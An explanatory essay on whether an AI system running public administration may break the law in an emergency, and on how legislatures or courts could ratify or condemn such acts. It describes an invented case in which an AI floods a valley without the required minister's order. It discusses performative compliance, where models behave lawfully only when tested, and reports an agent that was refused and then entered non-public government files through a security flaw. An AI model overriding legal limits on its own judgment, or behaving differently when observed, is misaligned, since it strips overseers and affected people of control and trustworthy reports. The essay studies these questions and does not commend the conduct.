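# Who should ratify or condemn an AI administrator's extra-legal conduct

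## What would count as extra-legal conduct by an AI administrator?

Public officials sometimes break the law in an emergency and defend themselves afterwards by citing the disaster they averted. Legislatures, courts and voters then have to decide whether the act stands and whether the official should be punished. Governments are now giving AI systems some of the work officials used to do, and a few of those systems act without a person approving each step. If one of them broke the law to prevent a disaster, it is unclear who should judge an act that no official had chosen. There is no known case of an AI system in government breaking the law with that justification, so the evidence has to come from human emergencies, from failures of automated government, and from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) went beyond the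 access they had been given.

### AI administrators

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out decisions of public administration with little or no human approval of each one. A system is still an administrator if people set its goal, fix its limits and review its results every month, but nobody approves the individual decisions. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) similarly describes agentic systems as ones where a person sets the goal and the boundaries and leaves the steps to the system.

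Some existing systems meet the definition of an AI administrator, though they make only very narrow decisions. Los Angeles and New York use AI to adjust traffic signals as conditions change, and no official approves each change. The US federal cybersecurity agency's autonomous systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year (Rozenshtein 2025, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*), too many for staff to review one by one. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro 2026) gives the example of a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that produces risk scores to support child-welfare screening. On paper, that system only advises, so it does not meet the definition.

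The advisory cases are less clear than they look. Santoro objects that in "human in the loop" arrangements, the human often appears only at the end of the chain, approving outputs whose objectives and trade-offs somebody fixed much earlier. An official who approves every recommendation without being able to question any of them provides little approval in the sense that matters here. Whether a system is an AI administrator therefore depends on how the office works in practice rather than on that official's job description.

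### Extra-legal acts and necessity

An act is extra-legal if it breaks the law or exceeds the actor's legal powers, is done for a claimed public good, and is not authorized by a lawful emergency power.

In most legal systems an AI system is not a person and has no legal duties, but *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the behaviour of an agent which takes real-world actions will still either comply with the law or violate it. Kolt notes that California's and New York's statutes on frontier AI already refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human committed it.

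Many laws depend on state of mind, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that concepts such as intent and *mens rea* (the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires) do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. This is less of a problem for administrative acts than for crimes. If a public body needs a minister's signature to do something and acts without one, the act is outside its powers regardless of intent. It is hard to say whether an AI "stole" a pump, but it is usually easy to tell whether the authority had the legal power to take it, and the lack of that power is enough to make the act extra-legal.

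The definition requires only that the administrator claim to act for the public good. An extra-legal act can still be foolish or rest on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and the body that judges the act decides how much weight the claim deserves. The most important claim is necessity, which means that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a much greater harm.

Lawyers also use "necessity" as the name of a defence, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, imagines police who torture a suspect to find a bomb in a shopping mall. They may deny what they did, insist that it fell short of torture, or argue that necessity justified or excused it in law. Gross instead proposes the Extra-Legal Measures model, in which the official breaks the law, openly admits it, and leaves the public or its representatives to approve the act or hold the official to account.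 An official who succeeds with a legal defence of necessity is not guilty of an offence, whereas one who pleads necessity under Gross's model starts by admitting that the act was unlawful. A concealed act can still be extra-legal under the definition above, but it lacks the openness on which his model depends.

### The flood case

The following case is invented. An AI system runs a river authority. During a storm it forecasts that a city's levee will fail within hours. Opening a set of gates would lower the river by flooding a valley, and a statute forbids flooding the valley without a minister's signed order. The system tries to reach a minister and cannot. It then does three things, none of which the authority has any legal power to do on its own:

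- It closes a motorway for six hours to clear a route for emergency crews. This is reversible, in that the road opens again (though some traveller's delay may have costs that nobody can undo).
- It takes privately owned pumps and sets them to work at the levee. This is compensable, because the state can return the pumps and pay the owners.
- It opens the gates on a valley of 400 homes. This is irreversible. Money can rebuild houses, but no later ruling can make the flood not have happened.

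The system reports all three acts at once and conceals nothing.

Each act needs its own plea of necessity, and the case for one act can weaken the case for another. If the pumps alone would have held the levee, the system had no need to open the gates. If the police had the power to close the motorway and could be reached, the system had no need to close it. Whether it was necessary to open the gates also depends on how likely the levee was to fail, given the information available at that hour, whether there was time to evacuate the city, how long the system spent looking for a minister, and whether it tried anyone else who could lawfully act.

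Invented cases tend to hide such questions by making everything certain. Gross concedes this about his own bomb example, where a reader may ask how the police could be sure they had the right person. He expects the public to raise such doubts when it debates whether to ratify what the police did, and it would presumably raise similar doubts after a flood.

Gross's theory also does not directly cover this example, because his article is limited to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorism and sets natural disasters aside. Hostility towards a group of people, which can distort judgement in wartime, is probably weaker in a flood. But rivers flood repeatedly, so a legislature has had every chance to write a rule for the night when no minister answers. If it still required a signature, it may have done so deliberately. The people in the valley could reasonably say that the signature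 was their protection against this kind of calculation.

### Emergency powers, errors and disobedience

Small changes to the flood case turn the opening of the gates into something other than an extra-legal act.

If the statute let the authority open the gates whenever levee failure was imminent and no minister was available, the system would be using a lawful emergency power. Rozenshtein traces American presidents' emergency powers to two sources. Congress grants some by statute, such as the Trading with the Enemy Act, under which Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March 1933. Presidents claim others as inherent in their office, as Abraham Lincoln did in the Civil War when he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money without authorisation. Claims of inherent power blur the line between lawful and extra-legal conduct, because an official who makes one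 denies breaking the law. A river authority has much less room for that argument than a president, since a body created by statute ordinarily has only the powers the statute gives it.

A lawful emergency power poses a problem when the AI that holds it also decides whether there is an emergency. Rozenshtein warns that a president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. In the altered flood case, the system's own forecast would trigger its power to flood the valley. If the forecast was bad, the authority may have misused its power, and a court could ask whether failure really was imminent. The dispute would be about whether the statutory condition was met, so nobody would need to argue that the law had to be set aside.

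If a faulty gauge instead sends a false reading and the gates open as part of a routine adjustment, the valley floods just as badly, but this is an ordinary error. Santoro separates administrative errors, which include bad calibration, poor choice of data and weak monitoring, from political ones, in which officials never properly decided how to weigh one group's interests against another's. Either kind can lead an authority to break the law without deciding to. In practice, conduct counts as extra-legal if the system had identified the legal limit before it acted and went ahead anyway for the sake of some greater good.

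Misreadings of the law are harder to classify. A system might wrongly conclude that an old standing order from the minister counts as a signed order. This is a legal error if the system reached that conclusion in good faith, but it is closer to a disguised extra-legal act if the system went looking for a reading that would let it open the gates. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists how to tell an AI's reasonable interpretation of the law from a rationalisation among its unsolved problems. Error and deliberate breach can also occur together. A system that knowingly breaks the statute because of a mistaken forecast has committed an extra-legal act, and the mistake weakens its plea of necessity.

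An AI administrator can disobey a minister without breaking the law. Suppose a minister tells the system to open the gates but refuses to sign anything. The system would exceed its powers if it obeyed, so it follows the statute by keeping the gates shut. Legal scholars who advocate "law-following" AI want it to behave this way. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe systems that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. A system might also defy a minister's wishes on a matter that the statute leaves to the authority, such as when to run its own pumps. That could be a good reason to replace the system, but it would not be a breach of the law.

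### Should an AI ever do this?

Lawyers debated whether human officials may act outside the law in a crisis long before anyone asked this about AI. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the usual answers into two camps. Legalists hold that a state must meet a crisis by entirely legal means, generally through constrained emergency powers, while extralegalists hold that a serious enough crisis calls for responses outside the law.

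The legalist view, applied to AI, requires strict legality. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, with government as their leading example, should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws and refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. On this view, the river system keeps the gates shut and keeps calling ministers, and if the levee breaks, the blame lies with whoever wrote the statute or failed to answer the calls. The rival position, necessity subject to later judgement, allows the system to break the law to prevent a much greater harm if it reports the breach immediately. A human body then decides whether the act stands. Gross makes that case for human officials, and John Locke made an earlier version in the seventeenth century, describing a "prerogative" to act for the public good without the law's direction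 and sometimes against it.

Much of the disagreement is about what restrains the actor. In Gross's model, officials cannot know whether the public will forgive a breach, and this uncertainty makes breaking the law risky, so they should do it rarely. An AI system has no career, savings or liberty to lose. According to the workshop proceedings, AI agents designed only to do what their principals intend by default lack the fear of prison and disgrace that helps keep human officials within the law. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. For the necessity position to work for AI, the risk therefore has to fall on a person who can feel it and who controls how the system behaves.

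Strict legality has weak points too. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues themselves write that the answer to when an agent should be able to take possibly unlawful actions is "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws. Their main reasons are that it is often hard to predict how a law applies and that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. That limits the concession here, because the flood statute is perfectly clear. But they also leave open which laws an AI must follow, and a rule about river gates might or might not be one of them.

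A more practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites experiments in which AI models behaved well when they recognised a test and differently otherwise. It warns of "performative compliance", where a system appears lawful only while someone is checking. A government could therefore adopt strict legality and still find that its AI administrator had broken the law, for example by flooding a valley. It would then need somebody to judge the act, just as a government that had accepted the necessity position would.

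### How far real systems are from the flood case

Most AI in government informs people or processes paperwork. The OECD working group reports that nearly all member governments of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI in some form, and it sees a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. Even the largest deployments are modest compared with running a river authority. Japan's Digital Agency has added an agent to a platform open to about 180,000 government employees, and says no government has offered one on this scale. The agent prepares, summarises and shares the minutes of meetings, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*. India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot answers more than 8,000 questions a day from farmers about agricultural schemes. Kannan's *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*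 describes agents that verify documents or process grievances as a possible next step. Even Albania, which gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in 2025, offers no example of an AI system invoking necessity to justify breaking the law.

AI agents outside government have crossed limits when there was no emergency. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for public figures on medicine spending was refused, then got into non-public files of Australia's Medicare statistics service through a security flaw, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at the time of a parliamentary hearing in October, the Australian government was still considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law. OpenAI called the access accidental,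 said that it "should not have happened", and did not claim that any public good had required it.

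## What does it take to ratify or condemn an official act?

Suppose the valley has flooded and a public body wants to treat the flooding as though someone had authorised it. The law of agency, the branch of private law about people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), has the most exact rules for doing this. American courts have applied it to public bodies, and comparisons between private dealings and official conduct in emergencies are old. Gross quotes Thomas Jefferson, who likened an official who breaks the law in a crisis to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorised deal for a child. When the child comes of age, the guardian has to explain the deal, and the child may disown it.

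The standard American text is the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, sets out rules that judges have developed. Section 4.01 defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the principal had permitted it beforehand. Sections 4.02 to 4.08 limit the power to ratify.

### The conditions of a valid ratification

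Only someone who could have authorised the act can ratify it. In *Cook v. Tullis* (1874), the US Supreme Court held that the ratifier must have been able to do the act when the agent did it and must still be able to do it when ratifying. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, finds in *Ratification* that legal systems disagree on the related question of whether the principal must have legal capacity at both times. English and Scots law require it. In the United States, a principal that existed when the agent acted needs capacity only when it ratifies, so the child in Jefferson's analogy could ratify on coming of age.

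According to *Authorization By Ratification*, a chapter of an older treatise, ratification must also take the form the law required for the original permission. If a statute requires a signed order, a minister cannot ratify the flooding by praising it at a press conference.

None of this requires the ratifier to be independent. In *Advanced Disposal Servs. E., Inc. v. NLRB* (2016), according to FindLaw's summary, a US labour regulator and one of its own directors approved their earlier unauthorised acts, and a federal appeals court accepted both ratifications. A ratification can therefore be valid but give the public very little evidence about whether the act was justified.

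The ratifier must also know what it is approving. DeMott's standard is knowledge of all material facts, and she adds that open-ended approval is ineffective because consent must be to something specific. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

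It is harder to say when keeping a benefit amounts to consent. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The state bar's client protection fund repaid the client. The insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment, but the court refused to assume this without more facts. The legal newsletter profhoffman describes a less sympathetic hypothetical principal, a company whose AI agent completes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and accepts a bad contract term. If the company keeps the goods, it may have ratified a term that nobody there read, and claiming ignorance may look like wilful blindness. A city that stayed dry has also kept a benefit, but no government could give that benefit back, so the city's silence is poor evidence of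 consent.

Governments already have a routine for small cases, in which an employee with no power to make contracts commits the state to a purchase. At the US Agricultural Research Service, the employee signs a statement explaining why the government needed the purchase and why no contracting officer handled it. Designated managers can ratify commitments up to $100,000, and larger ones go to a more senior director. Somebody could ask the same questions about the pumps in the flood case, but a person would have to sign the statement for the AI, and might have to guess at the answers if the AI's records had gaps.

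### Deadlines and other people's rights

The best-known American case on timing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994). The Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, lost in an appeals court on 22 October 1993 and had 90 days to petition the Supreme Court. It filed two days before the deadline, but it needed the approval of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in that court. He approved the petition by letter on 26 May 1994, more than 120 days after the deadline.

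The Court dismissed the case. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that agency law "at least presumptively" governed the question, and that the approval came too late because the Solicitor General could no longer have filed the petition himself. He added that the opposite rule would let the Solicitor General extend a statutory deadline whenever he liked. Justice Stevens dissented, but on the ground that the Commission had never needed approval. Not every court has followed the rule. Rehnquist cited a New Jersey court that in 1959 let a city ratify a lawsuit after the deadline for filing it had passed.

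Where the law sets no deadline, the people affected may wait a long time for an answer. The contract principles of UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for private law, let the other party set a reasonable period, after which the principal can no longer ratify. DeMott reports that German law treats two weeks of silence after the other party asks for a decision as a refusal, whereas in Belgium a long silence can count as ratification. The German default seems better for emergencies because it gives the government a reason to decide and fits Gross's model, in which an official may still face sanctions if the public "decides 'not to decide.'"

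Ratification also cannot defeat rights that other people have acquired in the meantime. The Supreme Court's opinion cites *Wagner v. Globe*, an Arizona case in which a police chief dismissed an officer without authority and the officer sued. The city council then tried to ratify the dismissal, and the Arizona court held that it could not.

The last condition is that the principal must ratify the whole act. DeMott finds that most legal systems forbid a principal to keep the attractive parts of a deal and drop the rest, because this would bind the other party to terms it never accepted. A principal who ratifies a deal is also responsible for how the agent got it, including any lies told to the other side.

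### Does agency law fit an AI at all?

Under section 4.03 of the Restatement, a person can ratify an act only if the actor was, or claimed to be, that person's agent. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a marketing firm sent an unlawful text message. Instead of suing the firm, the plaintiff sued five others, claiming they had ratified the message. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not have ratified it, because the firm was not their agent and had not claimed to be.

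An AI system may fail the same test. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's official commentary, which says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent and is merely an instrument of whoever uses it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points to a reason why: software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to act under the principal's control.

Legal scholars disagree about what to do with this mismatch. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly and treats it as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents taking rogue actions. Kolt also uses agency law mainly to analyse problems. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly.

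Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, wants to rebuild agency law rather than abandon it. Her "shadow principals" are the developers, who fit no existing legal category but keep influencing an agent's behaviour after someone else deploys it. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favours updating agency law step by step, on the ground that nobody can foresee enough to design a complete framework from scratch.

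For ratification, a government can avoid much of this dispute by treating the AI as the river authority's instrument. On that view, the authority, a legal body that acts on behalf of the state, opened the gates without the legal power to do so, and the ratifier can decide whether to approve that act. This is a little artificial, because nobody at the authority decided to open anything. But the alternative seems considerably more artificial, because it would require a court to find that a program consented to serve as an agent.

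Private agency law is only an analogy here. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, a commentary on its contract principles, limits the agency rules to voluntary relationships and excludes agents whose authority comes from the law. The rules would therefore not cover a river authority, which gets its powers from a statute.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law recognises an "agency of necessity" in narrow circumstances, without the principal's consent. The textbook example is a ship's master who sells perishable cargo because he cannot reach its owner. An AI that cannot reach a minister is in a similar position, and if a court extended the doctrine to it, the AI would have had authority all along and nobody would need to ratify its act. The flood statute is a serious obstacle, though, because the legislature gave the decision to a minister and required a signature. Under section 3.04 of the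 Restatement, an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as the principal's.

### Two questions and four verdicts

A ratifying body has to decide whether the act stands in law and whether the actor is to blame. It can combine the answers in four ways, although people who argue about emergencies often treat legality and punishment as one question.

| | Actor not blamed | Actor blamed |
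|---|---|---|
| **Act stands** | Ratification in full | Ratification with censure, or with claims against the actor kept open |
| **Act does not stand** | Indemnity, pardon or acquittal | Condemnation, with or without a penalty |

Ordinary ratification belongs in the top left, because it usually releases the agent from the principal's claims. DeMott explains that under American law the agent is not released if the principal ratifies only to avoid a bigger loss. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving its rights against the agent. So a legislature could validate the seizure of the pumps to settle who owes what to whom, and still censure whoever let the system run without a minister on call.

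The three devices in the bottom left have different effects. An indemnity frees the actor from liability, but the act stays unlawful, as when Congress reimbursed a naval captain for damages that the courts had awarded against him. A pardon lifts the punishment, but the public may still remember a conviction, so it is the least complete release from blame. An acquittal settles only whether the defendant is guilty, and another body may still have to decide what legal effect the act had.

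Gross calls most of these outcomes ratification or something close to it. He counts the captain's reimbursement as ratification even though he agrees that Congress did not mean to make the seizure legal. He also accepts that some ratifications legalise the act while others only excuse the actor. This broad use of the term is reasonable if the main question is whether officials can expect forgiveness, but it is less helpful to the people in the valley, who need to know whether they have a claim.

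Refusing to ratify is also weaker than condemning, because a refusal leaves the act unauthorised but does not have to include a finding that it was wrong. Under USDA guidance on unauthorised purchases, an official who refuses to ratify must explain the decision to the employee and the contractor, which is a sensible minimum. Condemnation requires a finding about what happened and a standard that the conduct failed to meet, and any person it names should have a chance to answer. But a body can condemn an act that it could never have authorised. For example, a court with no power to order a flood can still hold that the flood was unlawful.

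### What ratifying a flood would do

A ratified contract stands, but it is less clear what ratification means for a flood, which happened whatever anyone later decides. According to DeMott, American principals seldom invoke ratification themselves. Usually the injured party argues that an employer ratified an employee's wrong, in order to make the employer pay. On this view, a state that ratified the flooding would accept responsibility for it, as though the state had given the order.

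The residents would not lose their claims against the state. Another older treatise chapter, *Defences Of Agents Against Their Principals Continued*, holds that ratification cannot validate an act that is illegal or directly injures another person. *Ratification of Rules as Retroactive Rulemaking* describes a less protective approach in American administrative law. When someone challenges a regulation because the official behind it held office unconstitutionally, another official may then ratify the regulation. In some federal circuits this defeats the challenge, and no court ever reviews the defect. The article objects that ratifying a rule amounts to making it retroactively, which an agency may do only if Congress has clearly allowed it.

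If anyone can ratify the opening of the gates, it is probably the legislature that wrote the rule. A signed order from the minister would have made the opening lawful, but the reasoning in the election commission case suggests that the minister cannot ratify it afterwards. The signature protected the valley only because the statute required it before the water came. A minister who could sign a week later would be able to waive that protection alone, much as the Solicitor General would have been able to extend the deadline. Closing the motorway and taking the pumps are easier to ratify, provided that some official had the power to order them that night and still has it.

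### One act or three?

A body that approved the road closure and the pumps but rejected the flooding would go against the rule against partial ratification. lawx.in's *Section 199 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* gives a strict version, under which a person who ratifies one unauthorised act ratifies "the whole of the transaction" to which it belonged. The system did all three acts on the same night, based on the same forecast and for the same purpose. Separating them is also dangerous, because a government could approve whatever was cheap and popular and disown the part that ruined 400 homes.

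But the reasons for the rule favour treating them as three acts. The rule protects someone who dealt with the agent from being held to different terms. The motorists, the pump owners and the valley's residents made no deal with the river authority, and each group suffered from a different breach of the law. Ratifying the road closure does not help a family whose house is flooded. The evidence overlaps, since the pumps bear on whether the gates had to open, so one body should hear all of it before giving separate verdicts.

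A government must still ratify or condemn each act as a whole. If it ratifies the seizure of the pumps, it must also answer for any damage done in taking them. It cannot approve lowering the river but disown flooding the valley, because they are the same act.

The rule matters more if the actor has no money. Dutch law sometimes allows partial ratification, and DeMott notes that the other party must then pursue the agent for the rest and may find that the agent cannot pay, as an AI system certainly cannot. If a court treated the AI as an agent that had exceeded its powers, a refusal to ratify might leave the valley's residents with no one able to pay their claim, unless the court also held the river authority liable as an employer would be. If the AI is only the river authority's instrument, the river authority flooded the valley itself, and the residents can sue it whether or not anyone ratifies.

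## Why judge an unlawful act afterwards instead of authorising it beforehand?

A legislature can avoid most of the difficulties of ratification by authorising the act in advance. The flood statute could have named a deputy to sign when nobody can reach the minister, or let the authority open the gates once the forecast passed some threshold. Gross thinks this is the wrong approach to the gravest emergencies. His argument for judging officials afterwards rests on four claims:

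1. Some crises call for unlawful acts, and governments will commit them whatever the law says.
2. If the law stretches to cover those acts, the damage to the law outlasts the crisis.
3. Officials who must confess, and who cannot count on approval, will break the law only when they have to.
4. The public can judge what they did.

### The evidence for Gross's claims

The claim that governments break the law in serious crises is mostly an observation about history. Gross quotes Francis Biddle, US attorney general during the Second World War, who wrote that the Constitution "has not greatly bothered any wartime President." Gross would still keep an absolute ban on torture because it expresses a commitment to human dignity, but he expects the police to break it if they believe a bomb is about to go off. He thinks it naive or hypocritical to expect anything else.

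There is better evidence that emergency laws outlast emergencies. A US Senate committee reported in 1974 that nearly 470 emergency statutes were still in force, and that the country had been in an almost continuous state of emergency since 1933. Court rulings can also outlast an emergency. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson refused to approve the army's removal of people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. He wrote that a military order tends to end with the emergency, but a judgment upholding it as constitutional "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use. Gross adds that judges who know officials can break the law in an extreme case have less reason to weaken people's rights in ordinary cases.

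Gross expects several things to deter officials from breaking the law. Most officials feel uneasy about doing so, and they know they will have to explain themselves in public. They also risk lawsuits, prosecution or the end of their careers, and approval is less likely the more important the right they violated. In New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order and jailed the judge. He paid the $1,000 fine for contempt himself, and Congress refunded it 29 years later.

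Gross borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. An official can choose the best option and still have done something wrong. Gross therefore leaves the verdict to the public even when the act succeeds, although he admits that the public may get it wrong.

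In Gross's model, the law applies throughout a crisis, which is why an official who breaks it needs forgiveness. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2006) contrasts this with the attitude of Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, who said of the Cuban missile crisis that "law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power."

The claim about deterrence has the weakest support. Most of the officials in Gross's examples eventually got approval. Americans can sue federal officials personally for violating constitutional rights, but Gross concedes that the government now pays those officials' damages almost automatically. Officials don't often confess, either. Thomas Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase exceeded his constitutional powers, but said so in a private letter.

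A modern application of Gross's model has the same problem. In *Legality and Morality in International Law*, Westbrook (2019) uses the model to explain reactions to the missile strikes on Syria by the United States in 2017 and by the United States, Britain and France in 2018. Most international lawyers thought the strikes unlawful. Ten states endorsed the 2017 strike at the UN Security Council the next day, and many more gave political support to the 2018 strikes without calling them lawful. Westbrook treats these states as the public in Gross's model. But Westbrook does not record any of the three attackers admitting that they acted illegally, and Britain claimed that the 2018 strikes were lawful. The mild response to the 2017 strike also did not prevent the 2018 strikes, which fits the slippery-slope worry that Westbrook concedes.

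### Locke on prerogative

Gross treats John Locke's theory of prerogative as a prototype of his own. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, published around 1690, Locke argues that laws made in advance cannot cover everything, because legislators cannot foresee every accident and an assembly is too large and slow to respond to one, even if it is sitting. In his example, strict observance of the law would stop anyone from pulling down an innocent man's house to keep a fire from spreading.

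This is closer to the flood case than Gross's bomb example is. But the analogy is imperfect, because a house next to a burning one will probably burn anyway, whereas the valley was safe until the gates opened.

Locke says little about who should judge the ruler afterwards. He thinks people seldom examine a prerogative while the ruler uses it for their good, and that they consent by acquiescing. If a ruler abuses it and also controls when the legislature meets, there is "no judge on earth," and the people can only "appeal to heaven," which in practice means revolt. Gross objects that this consent is general and given in advance, so it leaves the public with nothing to decide short of revolution. He prefers Jefferson's version, in which the people or Congress explicitly approve a particular act afterwards, as Lincoln trusted Congress to do in 1861.

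But Locke did see a danger that Gross's model has trouble with. He repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors claim the same latitude as a right. An AI administrator could cause the same problem. If a system breaks the law in three floods and is right each time, people may stop questioning its decisions, and the authority may then replace it with a different system that hasn't earned that trust.

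### The case for deciding in advance

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) wants to write emergency powers for responding to terrorism into the law and make them hard to extend. After an attack, the executive could act alone for at most a week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

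Ackerman expects few emergencies to last under the rising threshold, because a divided society cannot sustain an 80 percent majority for long unless attacks continue. As the threshold rises, smaller and smaller minorities gain a veto. This should also make the executive behave better from the start, since the executive will soon need the opposition's votes. But Ackerman also notes that a government that needs those votes has more reason to hide its mistakes.

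Ackerman considers Gross's alternative a reckless gamble, because officials who come to see lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up panic so they can continue it. He also denies that terrorism threatens the survival of established democracies, so he sees no need to take the risk.

His escalator would do little for the flood case, because the flood would be over before the first vote. An older rule he describes seems more useful. In the Roman Republic, the consul who appointed a dictator could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist the appointment unless it was necessary. A modern statute could similarly give a river authority emergency powers but forbid the AI that would use them from declaring the emergency.

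Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, argues that judges, legislators and the executive can keep emergency action within the rule of law if they treat this as a shared project. He is arguing against Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who thought that emergencies expose the limits of law and so discredit liberal democracy. In *The compulsion of legality*, Dyzenhaus (2009) finds Gross's model an interesting response to Schmitt's challenge, but thinks that law has moral resources that can guide officials even under great stress, so they do not have to step outside it.

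He warns that this can fail in two ways. A legislature can create a "black hole" by exempting the executive from law altogether, or a "grey hole" by setting up procedures that look like legal protection but provide almost none. He thinks grey holes may be worse because they make arbitrary power look respectable. For a river authority, his approach would presumably require a duty judge who can hear an application by telephone at three in the morning and has enough time and information to refuse it. His warning also applies to ratification, since a legislature that approves every popular breach after a short debate has created something very like a grey hole.

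The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would leave more to the executive. They argue that governments always trade liberty against security, and that in an emergency the executive has the information, speed and secrecy to make that trade better than judges or legislators can. They conclude that courts should defer to the executive while the emergency lasts. They also doubt that emergency measures usually become permanent, which challenges Gross's claim about lasting damage.

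Their argument supports deference to an executive made up of people whom voters can remove. It doesn't extend to an AI administrator, even though the AI is faster than any minister and may have better forecasts. In the flood case, the statute had reserved the decision for someone voters could remove, but no such person made it.

### Gross's replies

Gross, writing a year before Ackerman, anticipated much of this criticism. One objection is that a government that breaks the law teaches everyone else to break it. Gross replies that an official who admits breaking a rule acknowledges that it still applies, whereas a government that keeps reinterpreting its powers teaches people that anything can be made legal.

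Another objection is that the model sets no limit on what the public may forgive. Gross largely accepts this, but answers, following the judge Learned Hand, that if people stop caring about liberty, no constitution will save it.

The most awkward objection is that he relies on a separation between normal times and emergencies that he calls unrealistic. He admits this, but says he relies on it less than his rivals do, because officials who face personal risk will use emergency measures less often. His reply therefore depends on whether personal risk does deter officials.

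Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, are impatient with this way of thinking, including talk of "saving the Constitution from the distortions wrought by sheer necessity." Their impatience seems justified at least for floods, since a legislature can plan for them. Gross has a better case when nobody foresaw the crisis, or when the act is so bad that a law permitting it would do lasting harm.

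### What happens to deterrence when the official is an AI

An AI administrator has no career or liberty to lose, and *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) adds that it would not suffer crises of conscience either. Neither Gross nor the critics above discuss AI in the works described here, so most of the following argument extends their reasoning and should not be attributed to them.

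A simple calculation shows what goes missing. Suppose that flooding the valley costs 1 unit of harm, that losing the city would cost 20, and that opening the gates would certainly save the city. An official who considers only these harms opens the gates when

chance of levee failure × 20 > 1,

that is, when the chance is above 5 percent. Now suppose that the risk of prosecution and disgrace weighs on the official as heavily as 9 more units of harm. The right-hand side rises to 10, and the official waits until failure is at least as likely as not. An AI with no personal stake goes back to 5 percent. Over many storms it would flood the valley far more often, and in most of those storms the levee would have held anyway.

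An AI's lack of fear is not entirely bad, because fear can make an official wait too long and lose the city. A system with nothing to lose may also confess more readily, if its designers have trained it to be honest. But Gross relies on fear to keep breaches rare, and his other restraints are also weaker for an AI. Having to give reasons restrains a person who finds it hard to defend a bad decision in public, but a language model can produce a fluent defence of almost any decision in seconds.

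Designers could replace fear with a fixed penalty. They could tell the system to add a 9-unit penalty to any breach of the law, or train it to be very reluctant to break the law. Either might work, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty in advance. A human official can be under an absolute ban and still decide in the moment to break it, but a developer or department has to decide beforehand whether to build an AI that is willing to break the law, and under what conditions. That decision looks a lot like the standing permission that Gross wanted to keep out of the law, except that no legislature has voted on it.

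Gross's claim about precedent also looks weaker. He hopes a forgiven unlawful act will remain an exception for "this time and this time only." But if a developer trains the next version of the system on the verdict, every river authority that installs it may get a machine that has learned when flooding a valley is acceptable.

O'Keefe concludes that advance approval matters at least as much as later review. He proposes that Congress vote on individual AI systems before the executive uses them in sensitive functions such as criminal investigation or domestic intelligence. The procedure would resemble the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, and Congress could attach reporting duties and an expiry date. He thinks advance approval is most important where later remedies are limited, as they certainly are for a flooded valley. But approving a system does not settle how to treat an unlawful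 act that Congress never discussed, so his proposal would still leave some acts for a ratifying body to judge.

### Putting the risk on a person

One possible remedy is to make someone else fear punishment in the AI's place. If the ratifying body refused to approve the act, the minister might lose office, or the developer might have to pay. Both would then have a reason to make the system cautious and to keep a human reachable at night.

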